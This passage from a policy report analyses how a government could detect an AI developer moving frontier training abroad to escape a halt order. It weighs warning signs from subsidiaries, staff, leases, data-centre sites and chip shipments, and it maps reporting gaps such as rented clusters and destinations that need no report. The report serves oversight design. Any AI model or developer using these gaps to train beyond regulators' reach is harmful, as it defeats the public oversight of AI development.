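Beijing blocked the sale in late April, which Fortune (2026) presented as evidence of how fast the two countries' AI industries were separating. From the start of June, Meta kept Manus staff out of its internal data systems, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). Early investors then arranged to buy Manus back for $2 billion, and Manus considered becoming a joint venture incorporated in China, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). In August, Manus announced it would operate independently again, according to CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* (2026).

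Beijing did have time to act before the sale. The move preceded it by about six months, and the public learned of the move within about a month. The ban took about four months from the announcement of the sale. If officials had started in July and worked at the same pace, they would have finished with about a month to spare:

6 months − 1 month − 4 months = 1 month

That calculation uses rounded dates from one case. It also assumes that officials in July would have recognised a problem that became obvious only when an American buyer appeared. Beijing could still reverse the sale afterwards, partly because the founders returned to China when summoned, but a government that responded to a training run four months late would find the model already finished.

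China has since tried to get earlier notice. Under investment rules in force since July 2026, companies must seek approval for foreign investments that they believe could affect national security, according to *China's new investment rules impact overseas expansion* (Lim and Loo, 2026). A draft export list published in October would restrict foreign transfers of ownership, foreign licensing and changes of control involving some AI technology. The restrictions would cover a model's core technology if the model took at least 10^26 operations to train, had at least two trillion parameters, or ranked among the world's ten most capable, 南风窗 reports. Technology already in the public domain would be exempt.

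Companies must register such exports in advance even before the list becomes final. Registration can be quick. According to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), an account affiliated with Chinese state media announced six days after the draft appeared that DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, had completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad. Advance registration would give a regulator more time than New York's system does. The United States has no comparable approval requirement for an American company opening a subsidiary in, say, Japan.

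### Staff who move and staff who stay

A developer that wants its own people on site has to offer them relocation packages, get them permission to work and perhaps hire locally. Each step creates evidence, but the company or the host government holds most of it.

Visa applications go to the host country, which has no general duty to inform the home government. Many short trips do not need a work visa. Singapore, for example, lets foreign engineers install or repair equipment for up to 90 days a year without a work pass, although they must notify its labor ministry. Some employees of American developers are citizens of likely host countries and could return there without a visa.

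Outsiders can learn of relocation offers if employees talk about them. At Manus, the layoffs gave staff a reason to talk, and a former employee confirmed to a Chinese news site that the Alibaba partnership was over. A developer planning a single foreign training run would not need to lay anyone off, so its staff would not have that reason to talk.

Job advertisements are easier to monitor because companies publish them. Manus advertised in Singapore for AI engineers, data scientists and development managers at 8,000 to 16,000 Singapore dollars a month, but TMTPost reported this only after Manus had moved its headquarters. Openings for AI engineers are also a poor guide to training plans. An advertisement for people who can run a network of several thousand chips, in a country where the developer has no known data center, would be more informative. But the developer could avoid advertising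 by using a recruiter or relying on the landlord's technicians.

Executives' travel is even weaker evidence. Flight-tracking websites show many corporate jets, and repeated visits to one country might coincide with lease negotiations. But executives also travel to meet customers and ministers, and they can take commercial flights.

All of these signs are less reliable because staff can log in remotely. A training run abroad may need even fewer people on site than the four engineers who went to Malaysia in 2025, and automation may reduce the number further. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, expects AI systems to take over much of the work of developers' human researchers within several years. Foreign hiring is therefore more likely to reveal that a developer is building data centers abroad than that it is renting computing power there for a training run.

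Remote work has one advantage for the regulator, though, because the engineers stay in the home country, where investigators can interview them and prosecutors can charge them.

### Could a regulator track key people?

Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists 28 ways to check compliance with an international ban on some AI research. Several would also apply to a developer preparing to train abroad. Intelligence agencies could use financial records to detect hiring and chip rentals, and officials could interview researchers. Companies could also be required to submit regular statements, signed by at least five employees from different divisions, that they were neither doing nor planning any banned work. A regulator could extend these statements to cover foreign training runs, so that keeping a plan secret would require several people to lie in writing.

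Scher's estimates of the number of people to track range from thousands to tens of millions, depending on who counts, with tens of thousands as a reasonable middle figure. If a regulator watched 10,000 people who each made two foreign trips a year, it would have to assess about 55 departures a day, nearly all of them for holidays, conferences or ordinary business. A list of the few hundred people who can run a frontier-scale cluster would be more manageable, but those people might never travel.

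Since 15 September 2026, China has been able to stop citizens from leaving if they break technology export rules in a way that endangers industrial or technological security, according to Associated Press' *China to enforce exit bans to protect national security* (2026). *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026) adds that Beijing had reportedly already kept senior AI engineers from travelling abroad, for fear that Western companies would hire them. These measures can stop staff transfers like Manus's, but they don't stop an engineer in Beijing from logging in to a cluster in Malaysia.

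### Whistleblowers

An employee could reveal a plan to train offshore before there is any public evidence of it. The staff who choose a site, prepare the data and adapt the code will usually know where the training run will happen. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judge whistleblower programs and interviews likely to be effective, partly because these methods can test many kinds of claims.

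Scher proposes secure and anonymous channels, rewards, and asylum for whistleblowers and their families. The rewards are modeled on the SEC's program, which pays 10% to 30% of the penalties collected and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. At those rates, a whistleblower would receive $140 million to $420 million from $1.4 billion in fines for a ten-week training run, if a law imposed such fines and the government collected them.

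Current state laws protect whistleblowers but do not offer rewards on this scale. California's frontier AI law bars retaliation against employees whose job is to assess or manage serious safety risks when they report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of that law. A plan to train in Norway would not by itself qualify as either.

New York's position is less clear. National Law Review describes a ban in the RAISE Act on retaliation against employees who disclose risks of critical harm, but that description predates amendments that may have changed the protection. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the governor had made the amendments a condition of signing the bill, and they aligned it more closely with California's law.

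Both states also have general laws protecting employees who report what they reasonably believe to be illegal conduct. Once a halt order was in force, an engineer who reported a plan to defy it would have a good claim to protection. Before the order, however, a foreign lease is legal, and an employee who reveals it may be breaking a confidentiality agreement. To get early warning, a regulator would need a law protecting employees who report planned foreign training runs before any order exists.

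### How early would these signs appear?

The lead time of a new subsidiary can be calculated if the developer creates it in order to rent an existing cluster. Assume that opening a bank account takes two to six weeks and that the company signs a lease and gets access as soon as it has one. Training then starts between one week and two months later. The total is three weeks to three and a half months. The other estimates rest on less:

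| Warning sign | Lead time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| New subsidiary for renting a cluster | 3 weeks to 3.5 months | Calculated, with an assumed time for opening a bank account |
| Transfer of core intellectual property | 0 to 3 months | Assumed; the companies can sign the contract on the day training starts |
| Announced move of a listed parent | 3.5 to 7 months | Observed from announcement to completion in two mergers outside AI; assumes training waits for completion |
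| Relocation offers and visas | 1 to 4 months | Assumed: up to 3 months for permits and 1 month to settle in |
| Job advertisements for cluster engineers | 2 to 4 months | Assumed time to recruit and start work |
| Executives' travel to negotiate a lease | 1 to 6 months | Assumed |
| Employees learn of the plan while preparing data and code | At least 2 months | Calculated from preparation time in one observed case |

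If a regulator found the subsidiary after a week and needed 30 days to act, it would have about 68 days to spare at the upper end of the range. At the lower end, its order would come 16 days after training began. If an employee reported the plan on the first day of data preparation, the regulator would have about a month to spare after the same 30-day response, but it cannot count on anyone coming forward.

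## What do compute contracts and building sites abroad reveal?

A developer can train abroad without a new subsidiary or staff on site, but it needs chips there. Unless it already owns a cluster in another country, it has to rent or order one, so at least one other company knows something about the plan. That company has normally promised to keep the contract confidential. Anyone can buy a satellite photograph of a building site, but the photograph doesn't identify the customer.

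### How developers buy computing power

Anyone with a credit card can rent a few chips by the hour. A developer that needs thousands negotiates with a cloud company, which may own or rent its building.

The loosest arrangement is a *reservation*, in which the developer pays a deposit or signs a letter of intent and the cloud company holds chips for it until an agreed date. A *lease of a finished cluster* gives the developer working machines straight away. Legally, it is usually a service contract under which the cloud company keeps the hardware and the developer gets only logins, so land registries don't record it.

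In a *financing commitment*, the developer promises to pay for capacity that doesn't exist yet, typically for years and whether or not it uses the chips. The cloud company uses that promise to borrow the money to build it. Nscale, a British cloud company, raised a $1.4 billion loan this way in February 2026. According to City AM's *Nscale bags $1.4bn loan as AI infrastructure shifts to private credit*, the loan was for chips to serve customer contracts Nscale had already signed, and the company could draw the money as it installed the hardware. The lenders therefore had reason to examine those contracts before the chips were running.

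Nscale's Narvik site followed the same sequence. In April 2026 Microsoft agreed to the expansion that would bring the Rubin chips there in 2027, according to The Energy Mag's *Nscale Secures $790M Financing for Microsoft-Backed Norway AI Campus* (2026). In May, Nscale (2026) announced another $790 million from five lenders. One of them, Eksfin, is the Norwegian state's export credit agency, so part of the host government was involved at least seven months before the chips were due.

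Some operators start building before they have customers. Stanciuc's *Nvidia-backed Firmus will build a 360MW AI data centre in Indonesia* (2026) reports that Firmus, an Australian company, announced a 360-megawatt campus in Batam, Indonesia, when it still only expected $30 billion of customer contracts. The Energy Mag's *Nscale Secures $3 Billion Debt Package for US AI Data Centers* notes that Nscale raised money for a site in North Carolina without identifying a main customer. If a developer took over a site like these late in construction, it would skip most of the building time, so observers would get much less warning.

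### Who finds out

| Purchase | Who knows when the developer signs | Who may learn later |
|---|---|---|
| Reservation | The cloud company and any broker | The press, if someone leaks it |
| Lease of a finished cluster | The cloud company, and sometimes its lenders | Shareholders, months later and usually without names |
| Financing commitment | The cloud company, its lenders and often its chip supplier | The press, often because the operator announces the deal |

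A grid operator or planning authority usually knows about a new site before any of this happens, but it deals with the site's operator and may never learn who the customer is.

Lenders can know more than any government about how rented chips are used. Macquarie, an Australian bank, arranged a loan for chips that Nscale rented to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. The bank required Nscale to monitor how ByteDance's subsidiary used the chips and to report suspicious configurations, according to *Nscale Must Ask Washington for a Licence to Keep Renting Nvidia GPUs* (Faisal, 2026). Macquarie was protecting its loan, but a regulator looking for a training run that had been moved abroad would want much the same information.

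Chip suppliers also care who the final customer is. In early November 2026 the Financial Times reported that Nvidia's sales staff were telling cloud companies to sell at least 51% of the capacity in new contracts to non-Chinese customers. According to Huxiu (虎嗅), they gave this instruction orally, so there was no document for outsiders to find.

A developer may also finance a provider instead of renting from it. Singapore business filings reviewed by Reuters show that an Alibaba subsidiary financed Speedmatrix, a Malaysian company linked to the cloud company Megaspeed. The filings are public, but the names in them would not lead a regulator to Alibaba unless the regulator was already looking for a connection.

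### ByteDance in Norway

Securities law requires only limited disclosure of these contracts. A company listed in the United States must report a major contract within four business days, but generally not if the contract is part of its ordinary business, which for a cloud company includes renting out chips. Accounting rules require a cloud company to disclose when one customer provides 10% or more of its revenue, but not to name the customer.

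When a company does file a contract, it can black out terms it treats as confidential if they are not material to investors. Galaxy Helios' *Credit Agreement* (2025), for a data center loan from Deutsche Bank, opens with a notice of such redactions.

ByteDance's lease in Norway is the best-documented example of what becomes public about these contracts. Nscale filed its prospectus for a New York listing on 18 September 2026 without naming its largest customer. Five days later, the Financial Times identified that customer as ByteDance, according to *ByteDance was Nscale's biggest customer before its IPO* (Dina, 2026).

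The evidence was in a supporting document, the $105 million Macquarie loan agreement. Nscale first signed it on 12 June 2025 to finance 2,304 Nvidia B200 chips in Glomfjord, Norway. The agreement refers to a cloud contract with a Singapore company, Spring (SG) Pte. Ltd., but doesn't mention ByteDance, so a regulator who read it in full would still have had to find out who owned Spring.

ByteDance hasn't disclosed when it began using the chips, but Nscale's revenue helps narrow down the date. Nscale took in $33.0 million in 2025, including $10.4 million in the first half, according to Faisal's figures. Morales (2026) reports in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* that revenue from Spring made up 73% of the year's total, or about $24 million.

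Nscale's revenue, second half of 2025: $33.0 million − $10.4 million = $22.6 million

Spring's minimum, first half of 2025: $24 million − $22.6 million = $1.4 million

Even if all second-half revenue came from Spring, Spring must have paid for some service before the end of June. That fits 虎嗅's statement that the rental ran from May 2025. The calculation isn't conclusive, because it relies on rounded figures and the early revenue could have come from other Nscale chips.

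If it is right, the public learned who the customer was about 15 months after first use. A developer could have completed four consecutive 96-day training runs in that time. The loan also came too late to be a useful warning, since Nscale signed it at most a few weeks before ByteDance started, and possibly after.

The cluster was small. If a B200, like a B300, has about 2.5 times the computing power of an H100, the 2,304 chips equal about 5,800 H100s. A training run of 10^26 operations would take 500 days on them, and one of 10^25 would take 50 days.

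### Other leases by Chinese developers

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in Southeast Asian data centers under leases with non-Chinese operators. According to Techzine, offshore training had been increasing steadily since April, when Washington restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) is dated 27 November, so some of this training may have gone on for seven months before the public heard of it. Semafor identifies the chips as H20s, which is odd, because Nvidia made the H20 as a weaker chip for the Chinese market and a company renting abroad could get better ones.

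Moonshot had an obvious commercial reason to look for more chips. In July 2026, three days after releasing its K3 model, it stopped taking new subscribers because demand was close to its machines' capacity. It signed a lease worth about $150 million for the B300 cluster in Indonesia, reportedly to train its next model, K4. That is close to the $139 million calculated earlier for a run of 10^26 operations, so a regulator would need to notice contracts of roughly this size. Moonshot cancelled the lease after the Remote access rule came out in November, according to Faisal.

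By early November 2026, Moonshot was also in talks with at least one European data center about clusters of 8,000 or more chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*, which cites CNBC. It mainly wanted them for inference (running a finished model for users), but it also asked about training. A regulator may not learn much from the stated purpose of a lease. Whatever use the tenant first gave, a cluster of 8,000 B300s with a fast enough network between them could perform 10^26 operations in about 145 days.

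In the largest known deal, Oracle planned to lease about 100,000 advanced chips in Southeast Asia to Tencent, a Chinese internet company, for $7 billion over five years. It dropped the plan under pressure from the Trump administration, according to *Oracle cancels $7B Tencent AI chip lease under US pressure, FT reports* (Stan, 2026). If the chips were B300s, together they could have performed 10^26 operations in 12 days.

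Accounts differ on how far the deal had got. ServerNews' *Oracle отказалась от облачной ИИ-сделки с Tencent, лишившись многомиллиардного контракта* (2026) puts the cancellation a few weeks after the two companies signed, while EconoTimes' *Oracle Drops Proposed $7 Billion Tencent AI Chip Lease After U.S. Concerns* (2026) describes only a proposal. Either way, American officials learned of it early enough to stop it, though how they learned is unknown. It probably helped that Oracle is an American company with a lot to lose in Washington. A foreign cloud company might have been harder to persuade.

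Nscale's dealings with Chinese customers extended beyond its Norwegian contract. On 1 December 2026, news emerged of agreements worth about $3 billion, which Hindustan Times' *Nvidia-backed Nscale struck secret $3 billion deals with Chinese companies Tencent, ByteDance* (2026) describes as secret. EconoTimes' *Nscale Signs About $3 Billion in Compute-Leasing Agreements* (2026) reports that Tencent planned to lease about 6,000 GB300 chips in Indonesia, while ByteDance's leases covered Iceland and Norway. The agreements were at different stages, and their signing dates are not public.

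| Lease | Signed | First public report | First use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba and ByteDance, Southeast Asia | Unknown | By 27 November 2025 | Unknown, possibly from April 2025 |
| ByteDance from Nscale, Norway | Unknown, probably by 12 June 2025 | 23 September 2026 | Probably by end of June 2025 (calculated) |
| Moonshot, Indonesia | Unknown, by July 2026 | July 2026 | Planned for 2027 at the earliest, then cancelled |
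| Moonshot, Europe | No lease reported | By 5 November 2026 | None reported |
| Tencent from Oracle, Southeast Asia | Disputed, a few weeks before cancellation if at all | By 4 November 2026 | Never |
| Tencent from Nscale, Indonesia | Unknown | By 1 December 2026 | None reported |

None of the six cases has confirmed dates for both signing and first use, so the full lead time can't be measured for any of them. In the two cases where training or rental certainly went ahead, the news came afterwards. The other four, which became public earlier, were large deals, plans or enquiries in 2026, when American officials and journalists were paying close attention to Chinese demand for chips.

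The known cases are also a small part of the total. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that Chinese companies would have remote access to about a million H100-equivalents abroad by the end of 2026, three quarters of them in Southeast Asia, according to 虎嗅. ByteDance's 2,304 chips in Norway are about 0.6% of that capacity. Journalists find the leases that someone leaks or discloses in a filing, and the unreported ones may be quite different.

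Renting abroad was legal for all these developers, and none was escaping a halt order, so they had little legal reason to hide it. An American developer evading an order would probably take more care, using a subsidiary with an unfamiliar name and a provider that has no plans to list its shares. But its home government could demand contracts and question staff, which journalists can't do. The public took 15 months to find out in the Norwegian case, but a regulator with legal powers might find out much sooner.

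### The rush before the rule

Chinese AI companies tried to secure more foreign computing capacity in November 2026, when they thought Washington was about to restrict it. *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026), a 12 November Reuters report published by AsiaOne, describes a major cloud provider's internal discussions about whether to secure Nvidia chips overseas. Some companies had contacted data center operators about reservations, and smaller AI laboratories were considering it.

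The companies were reacting to a bill rather than an announced rule. The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department regulate access to restricted chips through the cloud. The House had passed it 369 to 22 in January, and it was pending in the Senate. The companies feared that a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive, which broke on 8 November, would give the bill new momentum.

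The government didn't wait for the Senate. BIS submitted the Remote access rule for publication on 16 November, four days after the Reuters report. The rule took effect on 19 November, which gave companies 11 days from the start of the scandal. Putting even a finished cluster to use takes between a week and two months, so few can have completed a new move in that time.

Reuters reported no signed contract, and its account relies on three anonymous sources. The account is evidence that companies tried to move early, but not that they succeeded. The evidence would be stronger if some of Nscale's $3 billion of agreements dated from those days, but their dates are unknown.

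After the rule took effect, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance began moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to Chinese alternatives, according to AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). Chan (2026) reported in *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* that Alibaba warned the rule could affect some of its data center plans abroad. Lenders also froze loans to some Southeast Asian projects, according to 虎嗅.

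Announcing a restriction such as a halt order can prompt the offshore move it is meant to prevent. Congress debates bills in public, often for months, and a developer can legally reserve a foreign cluster during the debate. Suppose Congress extended the AI Kill Switch Act to training and passed it, with the department's rules due 90 days later. A developer that leased a finished cluster on the day of enactment could start training within one week to two months, so it would have been training for 30 to 83 days when the rules came out.

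The comparison with November isn't exact. The Remote access rule gave operators already serving Chinese customers 90 days to obtain a license, so existing customers had some advantage. Congress could remove that advantage by applying a halt law equally to old and new leases, but the developer would still benefit from having a cluster ready where American inspectors couldn't go.

A rush can still help a regulator, because similar enquiries from frontier developers to several cloud companies in the same fortnight are more informative than any single enquiry. But the cloud companies would have to report the enquiries, and they currently have no general duty to do so.

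### What outsiders can learn from a building site

Satellite images show land clearing, foundations, roofs, substations and cooling equipment. Cooling equipment is the most useful of these, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Epoch AI uses the cooling equipment to estimate how much power a site can handle, and from that how much computing it could support.

The last step depends on knowing which chips the site uses. A hall that supplies 42 megawatts to its computing equipment could hold about 30,000 H100s, or about 19,000 B300s with the computing power of 48,000 H100s. The chips are indoors, so an analyst has to get the model from a company announcement or guess it from the date. In cloudy places like Johor and Batam, an analyst may also wait weeks for a clear optical image. Radar satellites work through cloud but show less detail.

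Depending on the country, planning files can add details that aren't visible from above, such as floor plans, the number of backup generators, expected water use and a construction timetable. They often appear before any work begins. The applicant is usually the operator or a company set up for that one project, and planners have no particular reason to ask who will rent the machines.

Power applications can come even earlier, and they give the size of the planned load, but grid operators in many countries keep them confidential. Published figures can greatly overstate actual activity because data centre operators apply for power they may never use. Malaysia's supply agreements, for example, are largely unused, and a regulator that treated each one as a possible relocated training run would spend nearly all its time on empty or half-empty sites.

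Even a well-publicised site can have an anonymous tenant. In August 2026 the operator of a planned data center in Tydal, Norway, announced a 16-year contract worth 55 billion kroner, with an option to extend, but identified the customer only as a "leading American AI laboratory", according to Digi.no's *Gigantkontrakt for KI-datasenter* (2026). In Johor, satellite images can show how many halls Chinese-backed operators have, but it took reporting on the ground to establish that their largest customer was ByteDance.

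A site's purpose is harder to determine than who its tenant is. The same building can train models or run them for customers, and the tenant can switch between the two without changing anything outdoors. Electricity use can help distinguish them. A large training run draws close to full power day and night, with sudden dips when the chips stop to save a checkpoint or recover from a fault, while power use for inference tends to rise and fall with the number of users. The site's operator or power company could see that difference in meter readings, but only after training had begun, so it gives no advance warning.

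When a developer rents a finished cluster, there is no construction for satellites to photograph. The change of tenant is recorded in a contract and a list of user accounts. Site evidence can therefore help detect a foreign build-out, but it is almost useless for detecting a single training run on a rented cluster.

### Early signs and specific signs

The lead times below run to the start of training, or to the start of operations where that is the only date available:

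| Warning sign | Lead time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Power or planning application | More than 8 months | Assumed: the operator applies before clearing land |
| Start of land clearing | 8 to 19 months, in some places over 3 years | Observed |
| Financing commitment | 8 to 21 months | Planned dates from Microsoft's April 2026 agreement at Narvik |
| Finished roof | About 5 months | Epoch AI's assumption |
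| Reservation for a later date | At least 5 months | Planned dates from Moonshot's cancelled lease, counted from the first public report |
| Enquiry about a finished cluster | 1 to 4 months | Assumed: 3 weeks to 2 months of negotiation, then set-up |
| Lease of a finished cluster | 1 week to 2 months | Calculated; assumes access on the day of signing |

Planned dates often slip. Nscale's Glomfjord site was six months behind schedule in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Nscale's Active Contract Value Trails Contract Total as Norway Site Slips* (2026). ByteDance was already renting chips there, so the delay presumably affected a later phase. Across all sites, Nscale had 461,000 chips under contract at the end of August, but only about 25,000 were in active use. Training may therefore be a year or more away when a large contract is signed. Most of Nscale's contracts are also with Microsoft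 and Anthropic, which have plenty of ordinary uses for the chips.

The earliest signs are the least specific. If an analyst took two weeks to notice a finished roof and the regulator needed 30 days to act, about 106 days would remain before training began, but the regulator wouldn't know which developer to stop. A lease comes later but identifies the developer, or at least a subsidiary. If the cloud company reported the lease on the day of signing, the same 30-day response would end anywhere from 30 days before training began to 23 days after. With a 15-day reporting deadline, the range would be 15 days before to 38 days after.

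## What do chip shipments reveal?

A developer that rents a finished cluster abroad ships no chips, so export and customs records can't reveal its plan. Those records can help when the developer equips its own foreign site or fills an empty data hall. The shipment could fit on two or three large cargo planes. The 11,900 B300 chips that could perform 10^26 operations in 96 days would fill about 165 racks of 72 chips each, which would weigh about 230 tonnes at an assumed 1.4 tonnes per rack.

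### From the factory to the data center

Most advanced AI chips come from factories in Taiwan. Companies there, in Mexico, in the United States and elsewhere build them into servers and send the servers to the buyer. Each stage leaves a record, but usually with a different organization:

| Stage | Record | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Contract and delivery schedule | Chip supplier, server maker, buyer |
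| License, where required | Application naming the buyer and end user | BIS and other US agencies |
| Departure | Export declaration | Customs office of the country the servers leave |
| Arrival | Import declaration with product code, value and importer | Customs office of the host country |
| Delivery | Serial numbers and receipt | Seller, carrier, site operator |
| Installation | Warranty and software registration | Chip supplier, site operator |

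The US government doesn't see all chip shipments. A server shipped from Taiwan to Norway never enters the United States, so nobody files an American export declaration for it. American export controls still apply because they cover foreign-made chips that rely on US technology. But if those controls don't require a license or report for Norway, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may not learn of the shipment.

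A developer could also redirect servers it had ordered for a domestic site. If it sent servers meant for Texas to Norway, the only trace in the United States would be a delivery that never arrived. The server maker would know immediately because it would need the new address, but it has no general duty to tell the government.

### Chips removed from a home data center

Used chips are different because they ship from the United States. An exporter normally has to file a declaration with the US government for any goods worth more than $2,500, giving the recipient, destination, value and export control classification. For air cargo, the deadline is two hours before departure. Officials can therefore see who is receiving the chips, but perhaps only on the day they leave.

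Unlike exports to most other countries, exports from the United States to Canada generally need no American export declaration unless they require a license, so a developer could truck its servers over the border and leave only a Canadian import record.

Developers have little ordinary reason to move working chips abroad. The chips earn nothing in transit, and a company expanding overseas can usually have new ones delivered directly. Owners do ship used hardware, but usually to sell outdated equipment or return faulty parts for repair. If a developer removed thousands of recent, working chips and sent them to a foreign site, that would be much stronger evidence that it was moving a training run than a new order of the same size would be.

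After a halt order, though, the developer would lose less by moving chips abroad, because it could no longer use them for training at home. But many frontier clusters belong to cloud companies, which would have to agree to the move and might prefer to find another tenant.

### How the Remote access rule works

BIS already required a license to send advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. In May 2026 it confirmed that the requirement also applies to their subsidiaries elsewhere, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau* (2026). A ByteDance subsidiary in Norway therefore needed a license to receive chips of its own.

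BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that export controls did not cover providing computing power through the cloud, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The remote access rule narrows that gap by controlling the chips in the data center. Anyone who exports the chips, or transfers them within a foreign country, needs a license if they know the chips will be used in a data center that serves Chinese companies.

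Morrison Foerster put the threshold for "significant" computing at 12 million units of *total processing performance*. This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second:

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800 units per H100

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

The threshold of 760 H100s is very low compared with what a frontier training run needs. Running at 40% of their peak speed, that many chips would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations in 16-bit arithmetic. ByteDance's cluster in Glomfjord is about seven times the threshold.

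An operator can't avoid the rule by spreading a customer's work over several sites, because the threshold applies to the total across linked data centers. The rule also applies if a data center starts serving a Chinese company after the chips arrive. Data centers that already served such companies have 90 days to obtain a license, ending on 17 February 2027. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show their users. The exemption covers computing used exclusively for this purpose and requires reports, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers* (2026).

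BIS chose Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil for the rule's separate license requirement because it sees an above-normal risk that someone will divert chips sent there. It reviews applications case by case. The rule also restores license requirements for other groups of countries, which include Vietnam, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. (It also ends a separate export classification for model weights.)

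The data center provision doesn't restrict American developers, but it could help a regulator find one. Chip exporters and data centers must check who directly or indirectly owns their customers. A data center operator checking whether an unfamiliar Singapore company has a Chinese parent may find an American parent instead, and an investigator could later request the operator's records.

The same provision could also make moving offshore easier. If operators in Southeast Asia drop their Chinese tenants before the February deadline, finished clusters will become available. An American developer could rent one without shipping any chips.

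### What would the reports tell BIS?

An American developer doesn't need a license for chips bound for the five countries, "provided certain reporting requirements are met", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). These reports are the closest thing the US government has to regular official warnings about American developers' foreign clusters.

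Morrison Foerster notes that whoever exports, re-exports or transfers the chips has to report. In practice this will often be a server maker or distributor. The duty also covers shipments that bypass the United States, such as one from Taiwan to Malaysia, so these reports could fill a gap in American export declarations. But the seller can only report what it knows, which probably includes the buyer and the delivery address but not what the buyer will train.

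The usefulness of the reports depends on their contents and deadlines, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) doesn't give in its summary of the rule. Any estimate therefore has to start from the reports BIS already requires for other exports. For certain sensitive goods, exporters report the product's control classification, the number of units and the destination country. A report with only those details wouldn't distinguish a frontier developer from an American bank. But the new reports presumably need to identify the company, since the exclusion depends on where it has its headquarters.

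Those existing reports are due twice a year, by 1 August for exports from January to June and by 1 February for exports from July to December. BIS therefore learns of a shipment 32 to 215 days after it leaves, and a developer could finish a 96-day training run within that time. BIS used a much faster system for some less powerful AI chips in 2023, requiring sellers to notify it before shipping and wait up to 25 days for a reply. If it applied that approach here, it would know about a foreign cluster before the chips arrived.

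BIS can still change the rule's terms. It put the rule into effect without first asking for comments and is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

### Where no license or report is needed

The requirements for a shipment depend on its destination and on where the developer is headquartered. The table covers shipments to the developer or its subsidiary, with Switzerland as the example of a new headquarters location.

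| Destination | Headquarters in the United States | Headquarters in Switzerland |
|---|---|---|
| Norway, Japan, the United Kingdom | No license or report under the rule | No license or report under the rule |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | Report by the seller | License |
| Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Vietnam | License | License |

The largest gap is the top row, which covers several of the most likely destinations. The older half-yearly reports don't fill it because they exclude exports to members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an arms export control group that includes Norway, Japan and the United Kingdom.

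BIS could narrow the gap without a new law, because the rule lets the Commerce Secretary add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. Adding Norway would require sellers to report chips bound for American developers there. But the power is meant for places with a high risk of diversion, and Norway would presumably object to being listed with them.

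If a developer moved its headquarters to Switzerland, BIS would get better warning of its next shipment to Malaysia, because the exporter would have to apply for a license first. BIS would still get no warning of a shipment to Norway. It is less clear whether chips already in Malaysia would need a license. The rule covers transfers within a country, but a change in the ultimate parent doesn't move the chips and may not change who uses them.

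The exclusion covers shipments whose final recipient or end user is American, which raises the question of whether an American developer renting from a foreign cloud company counts as an end user. A Malaysian operator buying chips for a hall it plans to rent to an American developer might claim the exclusion on the grounds that the developer is the end user. The seller would then have a reason to tell BIS who the developer was. If a customer who only uses the chips remotely doesn't count as an end user, the operator would need a license instead.

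A license requirement doesn't guarantee that BIS knows where chips end up. Alice Huang, an associate of Nvidia's chief executive, reportedly helped arrange $12 billion of chip deals between Nvidia and the cloud company Megaspeed, and some of the chips may have gone to China (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Malaysian officials are checking whether chips that Speedmatrix imported were lawfully re-exported. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required permits for American AI chips leaving or passing through the country, EconoTimes reports, but not for chips that arrive and stay.

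*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. The 11,900 B300s would draw about 26 megawatts, so the chips in China could make up more than 50 clusters of that size. The smugglers had ready buyers and probably worked for years, whereas a developer would be moving one large cluster at short notice. Still, the estimate suggests that officials could overlook a shipment the size of one such cluster even where a license was required.

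### Customs statistics

Most countries publish monthly import and export figures, sorted by international product codes, that anyone can check without the developer's cooperation. Servers usually fall under 8471.50 (processing units) or 8471.80 (other computer units), and circuit boards under 8473.30 (computer parts). None of these codes separates an AI server from an ordinary one, or a used server from a new one, and the published figures don't name buyers.

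Assuming each B300 costs $50,000 including its share of the server, the 11,900 chips would be worth about $600 million. An increase of that size in one month's imports might stand out in a country that buys few servers, but it would be much harder to notice in Malaysia, which imports large quantities for its data centers and electronics factories.

The United States publishes its trade figures about 35 days after each month ends, so a shipment takes about 35 to 65 days to appear. Taiwan usually publishes detailed figures within about two weeks of the month's end. Because so many AI servers are shipped from there, its exports by destination are probably the better place to look.

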